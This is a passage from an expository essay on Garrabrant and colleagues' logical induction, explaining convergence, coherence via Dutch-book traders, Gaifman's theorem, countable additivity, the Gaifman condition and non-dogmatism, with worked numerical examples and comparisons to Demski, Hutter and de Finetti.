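where B rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and S rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60 cents. The trader never buys more than 1 − H shares or sells more than H, so it always holds between zero and one share. Here is one cycle:

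| Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.43 | buys 0.40 | 0.40 | −$0.17 |
| $0.42 | buys 0.36 | 0.76 | −$0.32 |
| $0.39 | buys 0.24 | 1.00 | −$0.42 |
| $0.57 | sells 0.40 | 0.60 | −$0.19 |
| $0.61 | sells 0.60 | 0.00 | +$0.18 |

The trader always buys below 45 cents and sells above 55, so a full cycle earns at least ten cents. That is half of what the original trader was guaranteed, but it is enough because the trader never loses more than 45 cents overall. The trader is also efficient, because a program can write out its formula for day n in polynomial time. The holding depends on all the earlier orders, so the formula repeats the same short expression about n times.

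### Doob's upcrossing argument

The mathematician Joseph Doob used the same strategy to prove that certain random sequences, called martingales, converge. In a martingale, the average of the next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example.

Doob counted upcrossings, which are passages from below a lower level to above a higher one. Suppose the values lie between 0 and 1 and the levels are 0.4 and 0.6. A gambler who buys a share below 0.4 and sells it above 0.6 gains at least 0.2 per upcrossing and can lose at most 0.4, on a last share that never recovers. No strategy gains on average in a fair game, so the average number of upcrossings is at most 0.4/0.2, or two. The probability of infinitely many upcrossings is therefore zero.

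Doob's argument assumes that the game is fair on average. A logical inductor's prices come from a deterministic program, and the logical induction criterion replaces the fairness assumption. The convergence result is stronger in one way, because it holds for every sentence, while a martingale may fail to converge in cases that have probability zero. But it gives no general bound like Doob's two bounds.

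For the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built, the limit on each trader's winnings also bounds the number of price swings. If the repaired trader is tenth on TradingFirm's list and a budget of $1 covers its losses, it can win at most 3 × 2^11 dollars, or $6,144. It earns ten cents a cycle, so the price can swing between 40 and 60 cents at most about 61,000 times, though each swing may take any number of days.

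### Four traders that enforce coherence

The limits must also meet the coherence conditions: theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get probability 0, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. The limits could break these conditions in four ways, since a sum can be too high or too low. For each, Garrabrant and colleagues give a trader that would exploit the market by placing the same order every day. In the last two rows of this table, φ and ψ are mutually exclusive.

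| Failure | Example of prices | Daily order | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem too low | φ at 0.90 | buy φ | $0.10 |
| Refutable sentence too high | φ at 0.10 | sell φ | $0.10 |
| Disjunction too high | φ at 0.30, ψ at 0.20, "φ or ψ" at 0.60 | buy φ and ψ, sell "φ or ψ" | $0.10 |
| Disjunction too low | φ at 0.30, ψ at 0.20, "φ or ψ" at 0.45 | sell φ and ψ, buy "φ or ψ" | $0.05 |

Suppose the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The trader pays 50 cents for one share each of φ and ψ, and sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents. If φ or ψ is true, the trader collects $1 on that share and owes $1 on the disjunction. If both are false, no share pays out. The trader keeps the 10-cent difference in every case and repeats the trade every day, so after 100 days it is $10 ahead.

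Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their shorter account that these are the trades of the Dutch book argument. A classical bookie needs only one set of incoherent prices, but under the logical induction criterion, winning ten cents once does not count as exploitation. The criterion therefore allows incoherent prices on any particular day, but not a gap that stays open forever.

Each of the four traders waits until the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where its trade could lose money. For example, until the process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other, some plausible worlds make both true, and a trader that has sold a share of each and bought a share of the disjunction owes $2 there and collects only $1. Each trader also waits until prices are close enough to their limits that the price gap it trades on will stay open. This is why the convergence theorem comes first. If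 prices never settled, the gap between the disjunction's price and the sum of the other two could keep changing direction, and a trader that kept placing the same order would lose money whenever it did.

The day is a number written into the trader's program, so the trader doesn't have to detect when the right day has come. Some number is large enough, and some trader has that number in its program. The criterion applies to every trader, including that one.

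The addition rule extends to any finite number of mutually exclusive sentences. For three such sentences, φ, ψ and χ, the disjunction "φ or ψ" excludes χ, so the rule for two sentences can be applied twice. Each order contains only finitely many sentences, so this argument proves the rule only for finite sums.

### Complements, equivalent sentences and implications

Since the limiting probabilities are coherent, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and a sentence is never more probable than its consequences.

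The addition rule extends to sentences that may both be true: P∞(φ or ψ) + P∞(φ and ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). This holds because P∞(φ or ψ) exceeds P∞(φ) by P∞(ψ and not φ), and P∞(ψ) exceeds P∞(φ and ψ) by the same amount.

These rules also hold for sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves. For example, PA proves that if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent, then so is PA. The limiting probability of "ZFC is consistent" therefore cannot be higher than that of "PA is consistent", even though PA cannot prove either sentence if both theories are consistent.

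On a particular day, the prices can break these rules badly. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the prices do not yet reflect how "and" works for two particular sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents, but ψ alone costs 1 cent.

### From sentences to completions

In the toy theory whose only axiom is "A or B", the weights of the three completions determined the probabilities of the sentences. We can also calculate the weights from the probabilities. If P(A) = 0.8, then "not A" has probability 0.2, so the completion where only B is true must have weight 0.2.

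PA has infinitely many completions, and each may have probability zero, as each infinite sequence of coin tosses does, so a probability measure assigns probabilities to sets of completions. Garrabrant and colleagues rely here on Gaifman's 1964 theorem. If the values of the sentences meet the coherence conditions, they determine a probability measure on PA's completions, and the set of completions in which φ is true has probability P(φ).

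To see how the sentences' probabilities determine the measure, we can list the sentences and divide the completions one sentence at a time. If the first sentence has probability 0.6, the completions that make it true get 0.6 and the others get 0.4. If "the first and the second" has probability 0.45, the 0.6 divides into 0.45 for the completions where both are true and 0.15 for those where only the first is. Finite additivity guarantees that the parts add up to the probability being divided. Any combination the theory refutes gets zero. Each completion is one infinite path through these divisions.

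The measure also assigns probabilities to conditions that no single sentence can express, such as the truth of all infinitely many axioms of some stronger theory. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this theorem as the justification for calling a logical inductor's prices probabilities.

### Simpler ways to reach a limit

The prices of a much simpler program also converge. It gives each sentence probability 0 until the deductive process lists it and probability 1 from then on, so each price changes at most once. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0, as coherence requires.

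If φ is independent, its price stays at 0 forever, and so does the price of "not φ", although the price of "φ or not φ" goes to 1. A trader can take a share of both φ and "not φ" for nothing every day, and one of the two is worth a dollar in every plausible world. For decidable sentences, coherence in the limit only requires waiting for each one to be proved or disproved. Coherence is difficult to achieve because the limiting prices of independent sentences must also be consistent with one another, and no proof will ever determine those prices.

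Abram Demski had already found a way to do this in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). Demski imagined building a theory at random. A simple random grammar produces one sentence after another, and the process keeps each sentence unless it contradicts the ones already kept. The process never stops, so with probability 1 it eventually keeps either φ or "not φ". Demski's probability for φ is the chance that it keeps φ.

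These probabilities are coherent. Every theorem has probability 1, because a theorem never contradicts a consistent list and the process is therefore certain to keep it eventually. If φ and ψ exclude each other, no run of the process keeps both, and a run that keeps "φ or ψ" eventually keeps one of them, so their chances sum to the chance of the disjunction. To get probabilities relative to a theory such as PA, one can start the process with the theory's axioms in the list. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* allows for this in a later version of the idea, which samples random programs instead of random sentences.

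No program can carry out the process exactly, because it would have to determine whether each new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski gave a program that approximates it. The program builds one random list after another, removes a sentence when it finds a contradiction, and ends each list as soon as φ or "not φ" appears. It searches each new list for contradictions longer than the last, so it misses them less and less often. Demski proved that the proportion of lists ending with φ converges to the probability of φ.

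Garrabrant and colleagues say that Demski's algorithm is also coherent in the limit. In their view, the main advantage of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable before proofs are found.

Before then, Demski's program can assign inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the grammar chooses a negation sign with a probability of 1/4. The sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is then four times as likely to come up as its negation. While the searches are too short to find any relevant contradiction, about 80% of the lists will have 7 as the digit, and the program would also give about 80% to each of the other nine possible digits.

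### Expected values

A reasoner may also want to estimate a quantity, such as the proportion of 7s among the first 10^100 digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for any quantity X that the theory proves to have exactly one value, between 0 and 1. (The same method works for quantities with other bounds.)

The expected value of X at precision k is the average of the probabilities of the k sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/k", "X > 2/k", up to "X > (k−1)/k". If k = 4 and these sentences have probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value is 2.4/4, or 0.6. On day n, the logical inductor uses that day's prices as the probabilities, with k = n.

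An average of probabilities always stays between 0 and 1. The more obvious method, multiplying the probability of each interval by a value in that interval and adding the results, can give an expected value higher than X can be. A reasoner that has not yet worked out that X has only one value may be certain of two intervals at once. If it gives probability 1 both to "X is between 1/2 and 3/4" and to "X is between 3/4 and 1", using the lower end of each interval gives an expected value of 1.25.

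As the days pass, the expected value of each quantity X converges to the average of X over the theory's completions, weighted by the measure from Gaifman's theorem. The limit therefore has the usual properties of an average. For example, if X and Y have limiting expectations of 0.6 and 0.2, their midpoint has a limiting expectation of 0.4. A quantity that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise has a limiting expectation of P∞(φ).

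In some completions, a variable has a positive value smaller than every ordinary fraction, and the definition treats that value as 0. For example, let X be 1/m, where m is the length of the shortest proof of "0=1" from PA, or 0 if there is no such proof. In a completion where "PA is inconsistent" is true, m is larger than every ordinary whole number, so X has such a value. At a precision of 1,000, "X > 0" has the same limiting probability as "PA is inconsistent", but PA refutes the other 999 sentences. The average over all 1,000 is therefore a thousandth of that probability, and it shrinks to zero as the precision increases.

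### No computable bound on the speed

None of these theorems gives a time by which a price will be close to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for a theory like PA, no program can compute such a time for every sentence, or even for every sentence the theory proves.

Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence φ and a margin ε, it would compute a day f(φ, ε). If φ is a theorem, its price would be above 1 − ε on every later day. One could then use the program to find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

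1. Look through all proofs for a proof of φ. If one turns up, φ is a theorem.
2. Look through all whole numbers b and all days after f(φ, 1/b) for a price of φ that is at most 1 − 1/b. If one turns up, φ is not a theorem, because a theorem's price would be higher by then.

One of the searches always succeeds. If φ is a theorem, it has a proof, and the first search finds it. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting probability is below 1, by a separate theorem about logical inductors. If the limit is 0.7, for example, the price stays below 0.8 from some day on, so the second search succeeds with b = 5.

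Together, the two searches would decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that for a theory like PA. So the function f is not computable. The same argument rules out any computable bound, even one that grows faster than any tower of exponentials, because the two searches could use it.

For the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, a program can compute an upper bound on how many times a price swings between 40 and 60 cents, because it can find the relevant trader's place in the list. In general, it cannot compute the day on which the last swing ends.

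The limiting probabilities are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of them, as the day-n prices do. But no program can take any sentence φ and any desired accuracy and calculate P∞(φ) that accurately. Such a program would again let us decide which sentences are theorems. We could search for a proof of φ while calculating P∞(φ) more and more accurately, and stop when we either found a proof or could tell that P∞(φ) was below 1.

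A program also cannot approximate all the limits from below, using guesses that only rise towards them. If it could, its rising guesses for "not φ" would give falling guesses for φ, because the two limits add up to 1. The limit for φ would then lie between a rising guess and a falling one, and the shrinking gap between them would bound the error, so the program could calculate the limits after all.

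Demski's probabilities are limit-computable too. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the exact process needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. A computer can approach the oracle's answers by starting with "runs forever" for every program and changing the answer if the program stops. Each answer changes at most once, but while a program is still running, there is no general way to know whether its answer is final.

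A reasoner likewise cannot tell from its past prices what their limit will be. If the price of φ has stood at 70 cents for a million days, φ may be independent, with a limit close to 0.7, or the deductive process may list φ tomorrow and send its price towards $1.

### Ruining finitely many days

The criterion also puts no restriction on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor whose prices are all set to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor with the same limits, and the same would be true if its first million days of prices were arbitrary.

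The proof takes a trader that exploits one of the markets and adapts it to the other by writing the first market's old prices into its formulas as constants. This is necessary because a formula may keep referring to an old price forever. For example, a trader might each day buy a number of shares equal to the price of φ on day 1, and would then trade differently in the two markets even when their current prices were the same. After the last day on which the markets differ, the adapted trader places the same orders at the same prices as the original. The net worths of the two traders therefore never differ by more than a fixed amount, so if one exploits its market, so does the other.

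But ruining the prices on infinitely many days can let a trader exploit the market. If every thousandth day's prices were 0, any sentence whose price otherwise had a positive limit would repeatedly drop to 0 and recover, and a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

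## Infinitely many cases: where countable additivity holds and where it fails

Finite additivity applies to a claim with finitely many cases, but many claims about numbers have infinitely many. For example, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, there is a smallest such number, and each even number above 2 is a separate candidate. Under countable additivity, an axiom of standard probability theory, the probability that such a number exists is the sum of each candidate's probability of being the smallest.

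A logical inductor's limiting probabilities are countably additive when the cases are sets of completions, but countable additivity can fail when the cases are sentences about the individual numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Sets of completions

In the measure from Gaifman's theorem, the set of completions where φ is true has probability P∞(φ). Suppose this set divides into infinitely many separate parts, where the first part contains the completions that make ψ₁ true, the second those that make ψ₂ true, and so on. Finite additivity doesn't seem to cover an infinite division. But Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that it is enough, because all but finitely many of the parts are empty. The argument has four steps:

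1. Every completion that makes φ true also makes one of the ψ's true. So no completion makes φ true and all the ψ's false.
2. Every consistent set of sentences has a completion. So if we add φ, "not ψ₁", "not ψ₂" and all the rest to the theory as axioms, the result is inconsistent.
3. A proof of a contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these axioms. Say it uses none beyond "not ψ₂₀". (Logicians call this step compactness.)
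4. So whenever φ is true, one of the first 20 ψ's is true. Since the parts don't overlap, no completion makes ψ₂₁ or any later ψ true.

The infinite sum therefore has at most 20 nonzero terms, so finite additivity applies to it. Carathéodory's extension theorem then gives exactly one countably additive measure that extends these probabilities to sets of completions that no single sentence describes.

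For example, we can add basic statements b₁, b₂, b₃, ... to the language, where bₙ stands for "toss n came up heads" and no axiom contains any of them. Each sentence contains only finitely many of these statements, so no sentence is equivalent to "at least one toss came up heads". But the completions in which at least one toss came up heads still form a set. If the first head comes on toss 1 with probability 0.35, on toss 2 with probability 0.175, and so on, halving each time, this set has probability 0.7. The completions in which every toss came up tails have the remaining probability of 0.3.

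### The first contradiction in PA

Countable additivity can fail for sentences that use "some number" or "every number". Let Eₙ be the sentence "n codes the first proof of a contradiction in PA", where "first" means the one with the smallest code. Assume that PA is consistent. Then every Eₙ is false, and a finite calculation can confirm this for any given n. So PA refutes each Eₙ, and P∞(Eₙ) = 0 for every n.

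"Some n satisfies Eₙ" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", because PA proves that if any number codes such a proof, there is a smallest one. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot refute this sentence. A logical inductor gives a limiting probability of 0 only to sentences that its theory refutes, as the next section explains. So "some n satisfies Eₙ" has a positive limiting probability. If that probability is 0.3, for example, the limiting probabilities of the individual Eₙ still add up to 0, not 0.3.

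The limiting probability of "PA is consistent" is then 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they note that it need not be particularly high. By contrast, "No proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than 10^100 symbols" is decidable and true, so its limiting probability is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n probability of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1, even though the probability of "PA is consistent" does not.

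### Where the missing probability is

The missing 0.3 belongs to completions that make "PA is inconsistent" true. Each of these describes a structure that satisfies PA's axioms and contains an object c that codes a proof of "0=1". For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code such a proof, so c is not an ordinary number. PA's rules for ordering numbers then make c larger than every ordinary number.

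Logicians call objects like c nonstandard numbers. PA's axioms apply to them, so c has a successor c+1 and a predecessor c−1, which is also larger than every ordinary number. The number of symbols in the "proof" that c codes is larger than every ordinary number too, so nobody could write it out.

The two results don't conflict, because countable additivity on completions applies only when the parts make up the whole. The set of completions that make "some n satisfies Eₙ" true has probability 0.3. The sets of completions that make E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on true are all empty, so their union is empty too. These completions can make "some n satisfies Eₙ" true without making any Eₙ on our list true because, in the structures they describe, "some n" covers more objects than the list does.

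### The Gaifman condition

In 1964, Haim Gaifman stated the condition that would rule this out. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that some number has a property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. Equivalently, the probability that every number has the property equals the limit of the probability that the first n numbers do. The example of PA's consistency violates the condition, because the first version would require 0.3 to equal 0.

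Hutter and colleagues describe a structure that contains the ordinary numbers and one chain of nonstandard numbers, and whose only operation is "next number". A property B holds of everything in it except one nonstandard number. If we put all the probability on this structure, "n has B" has probability 1 for every ordinary n, but "every number has B" has probability 0, which is the largest gap possible.

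The condition matters for learning from examples. A reasoner has Gaifman inductivity if it becomes certain of a true universal claim as it sees more and more of its instances, until it has seen them all. Suppose the claim is "all ravens are black", with the ravens numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The claim implies that the first n ravens are black, so its probability after n black ravens is

P(all are black) / P(the first n are black).

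Suppose P(all ravens are black) is 0.1. If the Gaifman condition holds, P(the first n are black) falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the probability that all are black, given that the first n are, rises towards 1. If P(the first n are black) instead falls only towards 0.4, that conditional probability never exceeds 0.25, however many black ravens the reasoner sees.

Giving the claim an initial probability of 0 also prevents learning. Hutter and colleagues consider a reasoner who treats each raven's colour as a separate fair coin toss. The probability that the first n ravens are black is then 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the probability that all ravens are black starts at 0 and stays there. After seeing a million black ravens, this reasoner still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and is still certain that a non-black raven exists.

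For PA's consistency, the instances are sentences such as "5 does not code a proof of a contradiction". These are theorems, so each already has limiting probability 1. The denominator is therefore 1 from the start and the ratio stays at 0.7, so checking more numbers provides no evidence for consistency.

### Why the full condition requires knowing all arithmetical truth

No algorithm has limiting probabilities that are coherent and also meet the Gaifman condition. For a theory like PA, such probabilities would have to be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one.

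We can see this by rewriting each sentence in an equivalent form with all its phrases "for every number" and "for some number" at the front. Coherence gives equivalent sentences the same probability, so the rewriting doesn't change any probabilities.

1. A sentence with no such phrases, such as "2+3=5", is decidable. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so its probability is right.
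2. Suppose "some number has property φ" is true. Then some ordinary number n has the property. If the probability of "n has φ" is right, it is 1, and so "some number has φ" also has probability 1.
3. Suppose instead that it is false. Then each "n has φ" has probability 0, and so does the claim that one of the first n numbers has φ. By the Gaifman condition, "some number has φ" has probability 0.
4. "Every number has φ" is the negation of "some number lacks φ", so its probability is right too.

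We can repeat these steps for sentences with two phrases at the front, then three, and so on. Only the third step uses the Gaifman condition, and that step fails for "PA is inconsistent".

Now suppose a program's daily prices converged to these probabilities. Let L be the sentence "from some day on, the program's price for this sentence stays below 50 cents". If L is true, its price approaches $1, so the price doesn't stay below 50 cents, and L is false. If L is false, its price approaches $0, so the price does stay below 50 cents from some day on, and L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

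This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a program's prices converged to the truth, "from some day on, the price of sentence x stays above 50 cents" would be such a formula. A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its limiting probability for L is neither 0 nor 1.

### Sawin and Demski's result

One could require the condition only for universal claims whose instances a program can check, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Logicians call these Π₁ sentences. A simple program converges to the truth on all of them by giving each one probability 1 and changing this to 0 if it finds a counterexample.

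The mathematician Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 about probabilities that a program can approach and that meet some plausible coherence conditions. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if every true Π₁ sentence has a limiting probability of 1, then some short true Π₂ sentences have limiting probabilities as close to 0 as you like. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", followed by something a program can check. An example is "this program stops on every input".

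This can happen with a sentence about its own price. Let D be the Π₂ sentence "after every day there is a later day on which my price is below one cent".

1. Suppose D is false. Then after some day, say day 500, its price is never below one cent.
2. "After day 500, the price of D is never below one cent" is then a true Π₁ sentence, so its limiting probability is 1.
3. That sentence refutes D, so by coherence D has a limiting probability of 0, and its price must fall below one cent after day 500. This contradicts the first step.
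4. So D is true, and its price keeps returning to below one cent. Since the price converges, its limit is at most one cent.

The reasoner ends up at least 99% sure that a true sentence is false. We could replace one cent with any smaller positive amount. If D instead requires the price to be below each positive amount on infinitely many days, the same argument gives a true sentence with a limiting probability of exactly 0.

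No program can approach probabilities that are coherent even in a weak sense, have Gaifman inductivity, and avoid 0 and 1 for sentences that the theory cannot settle. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that logical inductors lack Gaifman inductivity, since they have the other two properties. Giving it up seems to me the better choice, but only because a probability of 0.7 for a true sentence, unlike a probability of 0, leaves room for correction when someone adds a new axiom.

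### Keeping the condition and giving up computation

Hutter and colleagues chose the Gaifman condition instead. They work in a richer language than PA's and consider only separating models, which are, roughly, structures in which every true "some x" sentence has an example that the language can name. In arithmetic, that example must be an ordinary number. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one separating model, pick one such model for each sentence, and give the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

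"Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic" proves that an assignment meets the Gaifman condition exactly when the non-separating models together have probability 0. The paper's own assignment gives those models probability 0, so it meets the condition. It also gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating model. These two properties are necessary and sufficient for a reasoner to become certain of every universal claim that is true in some separating model, such as "all ravens are black", as it sees the instances.

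A probability assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition cannot give positive probability to every consistent sentence. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA's axioms, but only structures with nonstandard numbers make both true, so the condition forces the sentence's probability to 0. Hutter and colleagues accept this and require positive probabilities only for sentences with separating models.

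The larger problem is that their construction depends on whether a sentence has a separating model, which no program can decide in general. No program can even approach the resulting probabilities, a fact for which Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski. Once PA's axioms have probability 1, the earlier argument about arithmetic also applies, so the assignment gives every arithmetical sentence probability 0 or 1. The assignment can still be uncertain about empirical matters such as ravens, so it describes an ideal for learning from observation, but it leaves out the uncertainty about arithmetic that logical induction is meant to handle.

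### The dispute over countable additivity

Whether the failure over the numbers is a defect depends partly on an older dispute. De Finetti accepted finite additivity as a requirement of consistency but rejected countable additivity. His best-known example is a lottery that draws one whole number, with all numbers equally likely. If each number had the same positive chance, however small, the chances of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. Each number must therefore have probability 0, although some number is certain to win. Countable additivity forbids this lottery because it requires some finite set of numbers to hold at least 99% of the probability, even for a person with no reason to favour any number. De Finetti thought that a rule of consistency should not force such a preference on anyone.

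One argument for countable additivity is a Dutch book with infinitely many bets. A person who gives each number probability 0 regards zero as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if that number is chosen, and so would give away a ticket on every number. One ticket is certain to win, so this person is certain to owe $1. The usual reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Hutter and colleagues report a similar view, that countable additivity is unnecessary because experience is always finite. They answer that it is usually much easier to prove a result about the limit first and improve on it afterwards.

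Countable additivity also guarantees a kind of learning. Gong and colleagues (2021) discuss a theorem of Doob's about a reasoner who has countably additive probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem. The reasoner's probability for each hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the reasoner gives probability 0. The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this makes such reasoners arrogant, since they must be certain in advance that they will find the truth.

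*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* gives a third argument, based on computation. It proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can compute a probability measure that is finitely but not countably additive, and concludes that countable additivity is the right standard for bounded agents. This argument does not apply to a logical inductor's limiting probabilities, because no program computes them. Conditional on "PA is inconsistent", they resemble de Finetti's lottery, because the probabilities that the code of the first contradiction is even and that it is odd sum to 1, but the probability that it equals any particular standard natural number is 0.

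### Universal laws and the next thousand cases

Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, work out exactly how countable additivity relates to belief in universal laws. Their reasoner, Bob, watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He gives a positive probability to each sequence he counts as lawful, such as those a program can generate, and also to there being no law.

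As lawful data accumulate, Bob could fail to learn in two ways. He might never become nearly certain that there is a law, which they call Humean skepticism, after David Hume. Or he might never become nearly certain which law it is, even assuming there is one, which they call Goodman's skepticism, after Nelson Goodman. They show that Bob can have either kind of doubt without the other, and that he has neither exactly when his probabilities are countably additive.

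A simple case shows how the second kind of doubt can last. Suppose Bob gives probability 0.2 to "1s forever" and another 0.2 to "1s up to some day, then 0s forever". He spreads the second 0.2 over the possible days as in de Finetti's lottery, so that every finite set of days has probability 0. His remaining 0.6 is on sequences that start with 0. After the first 1, he is 50% sure of "1s forever". After a million 1s, he is still 50% sure, because the data have ruled out only finitely many days, which together had probability 0. These results would not change much if he also gave every law a tiny positive probability.

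But Bob is certain that the next thousand observations will all be 1s. Pomatto and Sandroni similarly prove that after enough data with a pattern, every coherent reasoner, with or without countable additivity, must be highly confident in its predictions for any bounded stretch of the future, so the doubt concerns only the infinite future.

Similarly, a logical inductor assigns probability close to 1 to the claim that none of the next thousand numbers, or even the next 10^100, encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but it stays at 0.7 on whether any number does.

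The resemblance has a limit. Suppose we add a property "black" to the language of PA, with no axioms about which numbered ravens have it. An infinite sequence of raven colours corresponds to a set of completions, and the measure on completions is countably additive. So by Pomatto and Sandroni's theorem, a reasoner with the limiting probabilities can become nearly certain which lawful sequence the ravens follow, but it may never become certain of the sentence "every raven is black".

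Suppose the completions in which all the ordinary ravens are black have probability 0.2. Of this, 0.15 belongs to completions in which "every raven is black" is also true, and 0.05 to completions in which it is false because of a raven with a nonstandard number. As the reasoner conditions on more black ravens, its probability that all the ordinary ones are black rises towards 1, but its probability for "every raven is black" rises only towards 0.15/0.2, or 75%. By the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor gives both groups a positive probability, so some gap of this kind always remains. The reasoner has learned everything observable about the ravens, but its language has no sentence for "all the ordinary ravens are black".

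### Whether a bettor could collect

If the gap were an ordinary mistake, a trader should be able to profit from it. Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" settles at 30 cents, and a trader who is sure that PA is consistent sells one share every day. After 100 days, the trader has $30 in cash. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that it is inconsistent, so the trader will never have to pay anything back.

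But PA never refutes the sentence either, so on every day there are plausible worlds in which it is true. In those worlds, the trader owes $100 after 100 days and has a net loss of $70. The possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

The trader could try to cover this risk by buying shares of E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, which cost almost nothing. In de Finetti's lottery, buying a ticket on every number would cover it completely, because one of them must win. Here, even buying infinitely many shares would not help, because in the worlds that cause the loss, the contradiction has a nonstandard code and these shares are all worthless. So the infinite Dutch book that works against the lottery doesn't work against a logical inductor.

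The $30 in cash is not necessarily a profit, because the bets are unsettled. Another trader could sell one share of "PA is consistent" a day at 70 cents and have $70 after 100 days, and no proof from PA will ever oblige that trader to pay either. The cash therefore can't show which of the two prices is wrong.

A judge who checks whole numbers one at a time could find a contradiction in PA, if there is one, but could never settle the bet in favour of consistency, because that would require checking every number. The parties could instead agree to accept proofs from a stronger theory, such as the set theory ZFC. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so anyone who had bought that sentence at 70 cents would collect $1. A logical inductor over ZFC gives the sentence a limiting probability of 1 for the same reason. But it is unsure about "ZFC is consistent", and a bettor who wants to collect on that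 sentence needs a theory stronger than ZFC.

For someone who cares only about the ordinary numbers, 0.7 is too low a probability for a true sentence, and no bet settled by proofs in PA will correct it. But the doubt is useful because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it lets the reasoner accept any sentence consistent with PA as a new axiom and update on it by the usual rule for conditional probability. If "PA is inconsistent" had a limiting probability of 0, updating on it by that rule would require dividing by zero.

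## Limiting probabilities of statements the theory cannot settle

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general rule, which they call non-dogmatism, that a sentence's limiting probability is above 0 if the theory does not refute it and below 1 if the theory does not prove it. This is why the limiting probability of "PA is inconsistent" is above 0.

### Buying each time the price halves

The proof uses another trader, which starts with $1. Suppose PA does not refute φ. The trader buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, a second when it falls below 25 cents, a third when it falls below 12.5 cents, and so on, so its purchases cost less than $1 in total.

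If the price of φ went to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares. PA never refutes φ, so on every day some plausible world makes φ true, and every share is worth $1 there. After ten purchases the trader is at least $9 ahead in such a world, and after a thousand it is at least $999 ahead. Its losses never exceed $1, so it exploits the market. The price of φ therefore cannot go to 0. (As with the earlier traders, the full proof makes the thresholds gradual.)

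Applying the same trader to "not φ" shows that the limit of φ is below 1 unless PA proves φ. Coherence already gives theorems a limit of 1 and refutable sentences a limit of 0. So the sentences with limits strictly between 0 and 1 are exactly those independent of PA.

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to assign probability 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to logical falsehoods, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the version for mathematical claims, which reserves those values for proved and refuted sentences, to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A logical inductor can break this rule on any given day, because its prices on finitely many days can be anything. It might be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but it cannot remain certain forever.

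The proof relies on counting a gain in any plausible world as profit. For example, if PA is consistent, a trader who buys "PA is inconsistent" never receives a payout.

### Infinitely many axioms at once

Non-dogmatism covers one sentence at a time, but a theory can have infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a reasoner that starts with pure logic and a symbol "∈" that no axiom mentions. The axioms of ZFC would make this symbol mean "is a member of". If the reasoner gave each of these axioms an independent probability of 1/2, it would give the first ten a joint probability of 1/1,024 and the whole infinite list a probability of 0, so it would rule out set theory without ruling out any single axiom.

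A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. If a program can produce a list of sentences that are together consistent with the theory, then there is a positive number ε such that every sentence on the list has a limiting probability of at least ε.

To apply the theorem to ZFC, let the nth sentence be the conjunction of the first n axioms. If ZFC is consistent, each conjunction has a limiting probability of at least ε. By countable additivity on completions, the set of completions where every axiom of ZFC is true also has probability at least ε. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski's 2012 paper with the first formal statement of this requirement.

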